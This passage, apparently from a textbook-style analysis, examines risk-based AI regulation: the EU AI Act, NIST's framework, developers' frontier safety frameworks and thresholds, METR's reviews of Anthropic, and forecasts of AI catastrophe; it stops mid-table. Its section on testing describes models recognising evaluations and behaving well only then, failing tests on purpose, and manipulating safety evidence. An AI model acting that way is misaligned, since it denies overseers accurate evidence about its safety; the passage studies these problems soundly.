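Kusche's remaining, more serious paradox is that whether a system is high-risk depends on how much it threatens certain values, but deciding this requires ranking those same values. The Act gives no rule for deriving the list in Annex III. The Commission can add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed, but there is no method for comparing, for example, a threat to privacy with a threat to a fair trial. The resulting list looks like a risk assessment but comes from political negotiation. The Red Book's separation of risk assessment from risk management is hard to apply here even in principle, because the Act defines the danger in terms of values from the start.

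Kusche also uses the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a risk, which people take through their own decisions, and a danger, which other people's decisions impose on them. An employer takes a risk by buying the hiring tool. The tool is a danger to applicants who need a job, whether or not they trust it, and they may never learn that it treated them unfairly.

### The assumptions behind risk regulation

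According to Kaminski, lawmakers who regulate AI through risk usually assume that people will use the technology and that the task is to repair it. A provider following Article 9 will ask how to make the hiring tool fairer, but has little reason to ask whether employers should use software to rank people at all. Risk regulation also measures harm in total. For the company in the example, reducing wrongful rejections from 160 to 80 is a success, but the 80 people still wrongly rejected lose a job opportunity and get nothing in return.

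Kaminski lists several tools that lawmakers could have used more:

- licences, which a company must obtain before it sells a system, possibly for limited uses only;
- compensation for people whom a system harms;
- a right for individuals to contest a decision;
- emergency shutdown mechanisms, and thresholds at which a company must use them.

Some of these criticisms apply less to the final Act than to the draft. The final Act keeps outright bans and adds a right to complain to the authorities. For most high-risk systems, people can also demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Discrimination law continues to apply, so a rejected job applicant can still sue. But the applicant must suspect discrimination and find evidence of it, which is difficult when the employer and the provider hold all the data.

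Kaminski also observes that "risk regulation" can mean a numerical calculation of costs and benefits, a public report that citizens can debate before a project starts, a way for regulators to concentrate on the worst dangers, or a company's internal procedures. People who expect public debate will be disappointed by a law built on internal procedures. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit similarly warn that the Act's mixture of product safety and rights protection may deliver too little of both.

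### NIST's framework

NIST's voluntary framework, which dates from January 2023, belongs to the tradition of internal procedures. It has four parts. An employer using it for the hiring tool might proceed like this:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the tool and make sure that staff can challenge it. This continues throughout.
- **Map:** describe the jobs, the applicants and the people the tool might harm.
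- **Measure:** test the tool and keep monitoring the results.
- **Manage:** decide whether to use the tool as it is, add controls or withdraw it.

NIST did not set a level of risk above which an organisation should stop. If two employers both got the results in the table above, with 45% of men and 31% of women selected, one could withdraw the tool and the other could keep using it, and both could say they had followed the framework. Each organisation also chooses its own measures of fairness. A scoring method like Murphy and Matthews's could make its reasoning easier to check, but the organisation would still have to decide which score is too high.

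This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank address the different dangers they face, and employees may discuss problems more openly if they know that the discussion will stay inside the company. But outsiders learn very little, and Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf when nobody outside can hold them to account.

NIST calls the framework a living document, which leaves its list of harms open to political change. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This is an example of framing in the STS sense, because the recommendation was a decision about which harms a federal framework should mention and required no new measurement of them.

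### What the people doing the work know

Article 9 and NIST's framework rely on organisations to understand their own systems. A 2024 study in the journal AI & Society gives some reasons to doubt that they do. Its researchers held about five hours of discussions with five people: three staff members of a medical device company, a cyber-security expert who worked on vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK medical devices regulator.

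The cyber-security expert described a braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all of which used machine learning. When the expert's team interviewed the safety engineers who had to sign off the system, the engineers said the vehicle had no machine learning. Engineers cannot list the ways a component might fail if they do not know it exists, so a risk register for these brakes could look complete and still leave out every failure caused by machine learning.

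The device company's research director described how its software screened images for disease in both Scotland and England. In Scotland a small team ran the whole process, but in England images passed through several levels of staff, and the software was used at two different points. Its measured accuracy depended on where in the process it was used. A provider who tested it in Scotland and sold it in England would have an accuracy figure that was correct only for the Scottish process.

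The study is too small to show how common such problems are. The researchers chose people they already knew from a project on autonomous systems, and many of their other partners refused to speak on the record. The story about the brakes is also second-hand, since the safety engineers did not take part. The researchers reply that a small study can still reveal something new, and it can indeed reveal kinds of failure that assessors should look for. One credible example is enough to justify asking whether the person who signs an assessment knows what is in the product. Researchers would need to survey many manufacturers to find out how often signers lack this knowledge.

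### The Digital Omnibus

If the Act's classes followed evidence about risk, one would expect changes to the Act to follow new evidence. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, is a test case. It postponed the high-risk duties for providers of listed systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027, and gave makers of regulated products that contain AI until August 2028.

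The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. This is evidence about whether companies and governments were ready. It has no bearing on how often hiring tools discriminate or how much harm they do, and the delay did not make those tools any less risky.

Unreadiness can still be a good reason to delay a law, because companies that do not know what it requires may produce paperwork that protects nobody. A risk-based case for delay would have compared the benefit of better standards with the harm that unassessed systems might do in the 16 extra months. The Act's own record could not inform this comparison, because legislators postponed the high-risk duties before anyone could see whether they worked. Smuha and Yeung had expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness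 at the end of 2026.

The amendment also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply in December 2026. Making such an image is itself the harm, so legislators did not need to estimate a probability. They only needed to know that the apps existed and to judge that nobody should be allowed to sell them.

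Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, trace the Act's design mainly to the EU's values and existing regulations, and find that empirical knowledge about risk played little part. This supports Kusche's view that the risk classes are political, but it does not show that legislators put hiring tools in the wrong class.

### In defence of categories

Political classification is not obviously a fault. Anyone can read Annex III and see that hiring tools are on it. Elected politicians argued over the list, voters can blame them for it, and an authority can order a company to withdraw a listed system that breaks the rules. A company that weighs costs against rights in a private document also makes a political choice, but nobody outside the company can see or challenge it.

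Leaving each case to the courts would also have drawbacks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention critics who think judges use the idea of a "reasonable person" to disguise their own preferences. Courts usually act after the harm, and only if somebody sues. Kusche's point that people may not notice a violation of their rights therefore supports having duties that apply before a system is sold, even though Kusche doubts that this Act will achieve its aims.

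*Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that regulation based on risk is right for AI, that important parts of the Act depart from it, and that the EU can correct this. If studies found that some listed uses rarely harm anyone, or that an unlisted use often harms people, legislators would have a reason to change the list, although they would still have to decide how to weigh different rights.

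This defence works much better for the risk classes than for Article 9. Legislators decided in public that a hiring tool is high-risk, but the company that sells it decides how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and the Act does not require the company to show applicants that decision. If the company published its fairness measure, its threshold and its reasons for both, applicants and regulators could dispute the residual risk as openly as politicians disputed the list of high-risk uses.

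## Thresholds and evaluations in AI developers' safety frameworks

A company that sells a hiring tool in the EU decides for itself how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. Developers of the most capable AI models make similar decisions about much greater dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They publish frontier safety frameworks that describe how they make these decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then.

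In their safety frameworks, AI developers describe an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a capability threshold, and plan extra safeguards for any model that has it. They seldom use the frameworks to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

### From a list of dangers to a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow roughly the same steps.

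1. **Choose the dangers.** Anthropic covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. OpenAI covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.
2. **Set the thresholds.** Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
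3. **Test the model.** Staff and outside specialists give it questions and tasks related to the danger. Anthropic stopped naming the tests in advance in 2024 because the best ones changed too often.
4. **Apply safeguards.** Anthropic uses programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and security measures against theft of the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and during development for one that reaches a further threshold, "Critical".
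5. **Decide.** At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, under the oversight of a board committee.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its rivals have contained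 the risk but has not yet matched them.

### Who chose the harms

Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophes, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and deals with other harms elsewhere. A model could therefore help employers discriminate against thousands of applicants without crossing any of the policy's thresholds. This division is reasonable if somebody else examines discrimination, as European regulators are supposed to do.

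Developers also choose different catastrophes to cover. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, leaving it to its rules on how people may use its models. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies sell similar products and can read the same research, so the difference probably comes from judgements about what a framework is for. Ziosi and colleagues, writing as risk management specialists, say, as STS scholars do, that the planning stage determines which impacts assessors emphasise.

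Ease of testing also affects which dangers developers focus on. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons and AI, but for now the company tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. OpenAI includes a danger in its main categories only if the company can measure that danger. This approach makes sense for a testing programme, but dangers without a good test get less attention. Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so their frameworks would have been little help with a harm like the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

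STS scholars have objected to the word "frontier". Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Jack Stilgoe complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". He wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the risks on the agenda were "mostly imaginary". Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase to at least 2018, when Chinese news sources used it neutrally for advanced research. The association with danger came from a July 2023 paper, partly written by OpenAI staff, which defined frontier AI as models that might have capabilities dangerous to public safety. The UK government soon renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and used nearly the same definition.

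Stilgoe was therefore wrong about who coined the phrase but had a good case about who gave it its current meaning. The definition directs attention to what a model can do rather than to who uses it and on whom. This suits companies that build models better than it suits people harmed by their use, such as someone the police have misidentified. The claim about imaginary risks is weaker now than it was in 2023. The idea that AI might greatly speed up its own development sounded speculative then, but by 2026 outside researchers were measuring how much it had done so. A critic can accept that such dangers exist and still object that governments gave them too much priority.

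### How much harm a threshold allows

"Significantly help" could mean that a novice becomes twice as likely to succeed in making a weapon, or ten times as likely. Whoever interprets the phrase also decides how much extra danger the public will live with. OpenAI's framework is more specific about severity. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it does not give a probability above which that harm becomes unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer that states no tolerable level of risk still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders can hardly examine a level set this way. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance.

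Developers also have to choose what to compare a model with. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, such as existing tools or competitors' models. Suppose each new model raises the risk of a certain kind of attack by 10% over the best model already available. Suppose also that one company allows increases of up to 15% over existing models, while another allows up to 50% over the tools of 2021.

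| Release | Risk (2021 tools = 100) | Within 15% of the best existing model? | Within 50% of 2021 tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 121 | Yes | Yes |
| 4th | 146 | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 161 | Yes | No |
| 10th | 259 | Yes | No |

Every release passes under the first rule, and the risk more than doubles. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem because it compares a model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold likewise compares a model with a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

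Both companies nevertheless allow comparisons with competitors when deciding how to handle a dangerous model. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members, must approve a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

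The argument for marginal risk is sound for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get an equally useful one elsewhere. But if two companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, because attackers would switch to the other, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem. Its preferred solution is for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

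### What a test can show

A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, who also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. A model that fails a test may be more capable than it looks, because the testers used poor methods. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably miss the ability, while a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one success.

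Engineers usually allow for such errors with a safety margin. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer in the computing power used to train a model, so that tests would detect warning signs well before a model became dangerous. The company removed the figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how abilities would grow with computing power.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". That month's risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, so its conclusion on automated research depended partly on employees' judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in May that the report did not adequately support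 this conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

Evaluation results are harder to interpret if the model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as the likelier test 83% of the time. People would do so 92% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

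Suppose a model would exceed its instructions in 10% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of them. If the next model is no safer but recognises 95% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5% and may believe the model has become safer. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way until 2015, although the company's engineers had written the software to do it. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose. Anthropic accepts in its policy that future systems might manipulate evidence about their own safety, and says that developers would then need very high standards of proof.

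A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. If testers see the model deceive someone, they have found a problem. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, especially when testers cannot tell how often the model thought it was being tested.

### Limits that somebody else sets

Aviation regulators publish their limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, which they derived from past experience with large airliners:

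- serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours;
- about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which gives one in 10 million hours;
- a new design might have about 100 different failures of this kind, so each may happen once in a billion hours.

The NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear power in 1986. Under one of them, the risk that a reactor accident will promptly kill an average person living within a mile of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in other accidents. If the risk from other accidents is 5 in 10,000 a year, the goal is 5 in 10 million. This is a policy goal and not a legal limit that each plant must prove it meets.

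Both numbers rest on value judgements, namely that the old accident rate was tolerable for aircraft and that 0.1% was small enough for reactors. Testing alone also cannot confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours. But the numbers are public and apply equally to competing manufacturers, and a company that fails to meet one cannot change it.

The EU's Code of Practice is a compromise between such limits and self-set thresholds. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for the main risks, based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must justify why these acceptance criteria keep the risk acceptable, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but may use a verbal rating such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a probability distribution.

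The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the test, for abilities the tests miss, and for users who get around the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk. One developer could apply safeguards at half the dangerous level of ability and another at nine tenths, and each would have to persuade the EU's AI Office that its margin was appropriate.

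The Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so OpenAI, which signed, must assess manipulation even though its own framework dropped persuasion. California relies more on the companies' own promises. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause will be harder to fine than one that promises to pause.

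### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

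| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The scores also depend on judgements about which criteria to use and how to weight them. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, was also the lead author of the proposal they used as a benchmark. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and that they measured what companies had promised on paper, which may differ from what the companies do. But they published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company can dispute any of them. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before the 2026 rewrite.

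Low scores have more than one cause. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in managing these risks into three types. In the first, scientists have not agreed on a method. In the second, the new practices conflict with established risk management. In the third, companies have not carried out what specialists already agree on. Models' ability to detect tests is a problem of the first type. Thresholds without a stated tolerance seem to belong to the second, because conventional assessors compare estimated risk with a risk limit, while these developers check whether a model has a described ability.

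The lack of internal auditors is a problem of the third type. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not mention an executive responsible for risk. Companies in other industries have had both for decades, so the newness of AI science is a poor excuse.

### Applying the thresholds in 2026

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and if automation is plausibly a major cause and likely to speed up progress further. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the combined yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

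In July Anthropic clarified that the total rate of progress has to rise for the threshold to be met. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools restored it. AI would then have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold would not be met. This requirement makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but someone worried about how much of the research people still understand might see the same facts as a warning.

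In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement left out most of this uncertainty, as happened with the waste figures in Massachusetts.

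METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results, most of them based on an index of benchmark scores:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
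| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The result depends partly on framing, since including other developers' models lowers it from 1.9 to 1.4. Even apart from that choice, the confidence interval extends well above and below 2. METR's staff could not settle by measurement alone whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR judged that Anthropic had crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

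The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason when the danger is faster AI development, but redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Readers therefore have some grounds to trust METR, but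 they cannot repeat its analysis.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company had written a day earlier that its newest model had not met the threshold, and both statements can be true.

The decision is a clear case of inductive risk. The evidence was consistent with a pace somewhat below the threshold or well above it, so Anthropic had to decide whether a false alarm or a late warning would be worse, and it chose to risk a false alarm. Waiting for proof would have defeated much of the purpose of a threshold meant to catch acceleration early. But a false alarm would also have had little consequence for Anthropic, because meeting the threshold does not in itself oblige it to pause.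 The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but on a literal reading, a forecast about future models does not trigger this requirement.

Capability thresholds also leave out some reasons for holding a model back. If a developer cancelled a release because the model kept deceiving its testers, the decision would show that the company enforced a standard it had set itself. But outsiders could not use thresholds like those in OpenAI's 2025 framework to tell how far the model had fallen short, because those thresholds describe dangerous abilities rather than behaviour such as deception.

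### The developers' case

Developers can fairly say that the science is too young for numerical limits. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with so little experience. Nuclear engineers had far more data about pumps and pipes than AI developers have about misuse of their models, but the NRC still had to withdraw its support for the Rasmussen study's overall risk figure. Nobody knows enough for an AI company to promise a risk below one in a million.

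Developers can also defend changing their thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic downgraded one for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, because it had concluded that the abilities it first described did not justify stricter safeguards. Keeping a mistaken threshold to look consistent would have wasted effort. But the company that changes the rule also has to obey it, and Stelling and colleagues found commitments at several companies that had become weaker without a clear justification. The July clarification ruled out one way of meeting a threshold just as Anthropic was approaching it. That timing looks suspicious at first, but four months later the company said it had met the threshold anyway.

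The developers' best argument is that other people can criticise a published judgement, which they could not do if developers kept their reasoning private until they could express it as a reliable number. Without Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, METR would have had no standard to compare its estimate of 1.9 against. METR's verdicts have also differed between reports. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but two months later it rejected the company's reasoning on automated research.

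None of this explains why the developer should have the final word. METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic's August report, but it had no power to declare the threshold crossed. Giving an outside body that power would not require better tests or a precise estimate of harm.

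## Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe

AI developers mostly avoid stating the probability of a catastrophe in their safety frameworks, but many other people have estimated it. Some give a single probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, based on their overall judgement. Others describe a chain of events that would end in disaster, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results, as engineers do with a reactor's event tree. Only the second method lets other people check how the forecaster arrived at the number, but it omits any route to catastrophe that nobody has written down, which an overall judgement can include.

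### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The group asked how likely they thought AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some of them gave very large figures. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean.

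Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He complained that many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to critics that the survey asked about extinction or something similar in four ways. Three versions had a median of 5% and the other 10%. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words, but this only partly answers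 Dietterich, because all four versions raised the idea of extinction.

In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who work in STS, asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, without suggesting an answer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses the 4,260 completed surveys. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, but it does not contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about unemployment.

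The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. Hadshar describes its 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most recent forecasts, from a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026.

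| Exercise | Outcome | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| | | Experts | 3% |
| Project with 22 people | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, mainly superforecasters | 0.12% |
| | | Worried experts | 20% |
| 2026 panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Experts, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
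| | | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |

Small changes in how the outcome is defined can change the estimate a lot. In the 22-person project, the sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1%, and the worried experts' from 20% to 32%, when the question became whether more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

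The 2026 figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so they separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. A single number combines the two. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Two readers might both accept the panel's figures of 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one, but one might put the chance of rapid progress at 20% and the other at 80%. Ignoring anything in between, the first reader's overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%, and the second's is 8.4%.

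A median also hides how unsure each forecaster is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. Summaries can also misstate what forecasters were asked. After readers objected to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of one question. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was.

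### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of this kind. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts what people do owes them a justification that others can examine.
2. Forecasters cannot take the probability of AI extinction from past cases, because no past event is similar enough.
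3. They cannot calculate it from a theory either, as astronomers can for an asteroid.
4. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare.
5. The probabilities therefore cannot justify restrictions.

Many forecasters would reply to the first premise, as Bayesians do, that a government that declines to act is also judging a probability. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) adds that risk managers have to work with imprecise and contested estimates whenever doing nothing is just one of the options. Governments therefore cannot avoid judging the danger, though they could do so without putting a number on it.

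Price also thinks the lack of statistics is a matter of degree. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers spoke of a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had many trials to go on. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was close. But the engineers knew the design and had examined seals damaged on earlier flights. Nobody has comparable experience with AI that surpasses people at everything, so the example supports expert judgement in general more than it supports these forecasts.

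The evidence so far supports the fourth premise. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did equally well overall, so their records give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Waiting would not help much either. Suppose someone gives the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried experts' 20% a 50% chance each of being right, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The sceptics gave this outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried experts 80%. By Bayes' theorem, the person's confidence in the sceptics should rise from 50% to only about 56%.

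These estimates may still be useful, depending on the decision. The rule for restricting a chemical sets a threshold probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. If a safety test costs 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 10,000, the threshold is about 0.01%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried experts' estimate of 20% are both above it, so both groups should support the test. If a ban costs 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 20, the threshold is about 5%, so only the worried experts should support the ban.

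Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore most persuasive for expensive measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a global halt partly with individuals' forecasts, including 20% from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bengio's figure was for a catastrophic outcome, and Amodei's was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means extinction, and a reader cannot tell from the percentages what evidence would have changed them.

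### Estimating the risk step by step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to make the reasoning visible. They work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored AI developers' safety frameworks. They tried their method on cyberattacks, where AI already helps criminals and past losses provide some data. It has six steps:

1. **Scenario.** Choose an attacker, a target and a method, such as a gang that attacks a small business with ransomware, which locks the victim's files until it pays. The team's categories gave 560 combinations, and it modelled nine scenarios.
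2. **Event chain.** Divide the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Baseline.** Estimate these quantities without AI, from past incidents. To test its reviewing process, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.
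4. **Indicators.** Find benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, with tasks that resemble parts of the attack, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. **Expert elicitation.** Ask specialists what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.
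6. **Aggregation.** A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible yearly losses.

An invented example shows what happens to disagreements during this process. Criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year. For an attack to succeed, they have to get into a network, reach valuable files and force the victim to pay.

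| | Gets in | Reaches files | Forces payment | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Expert B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 |

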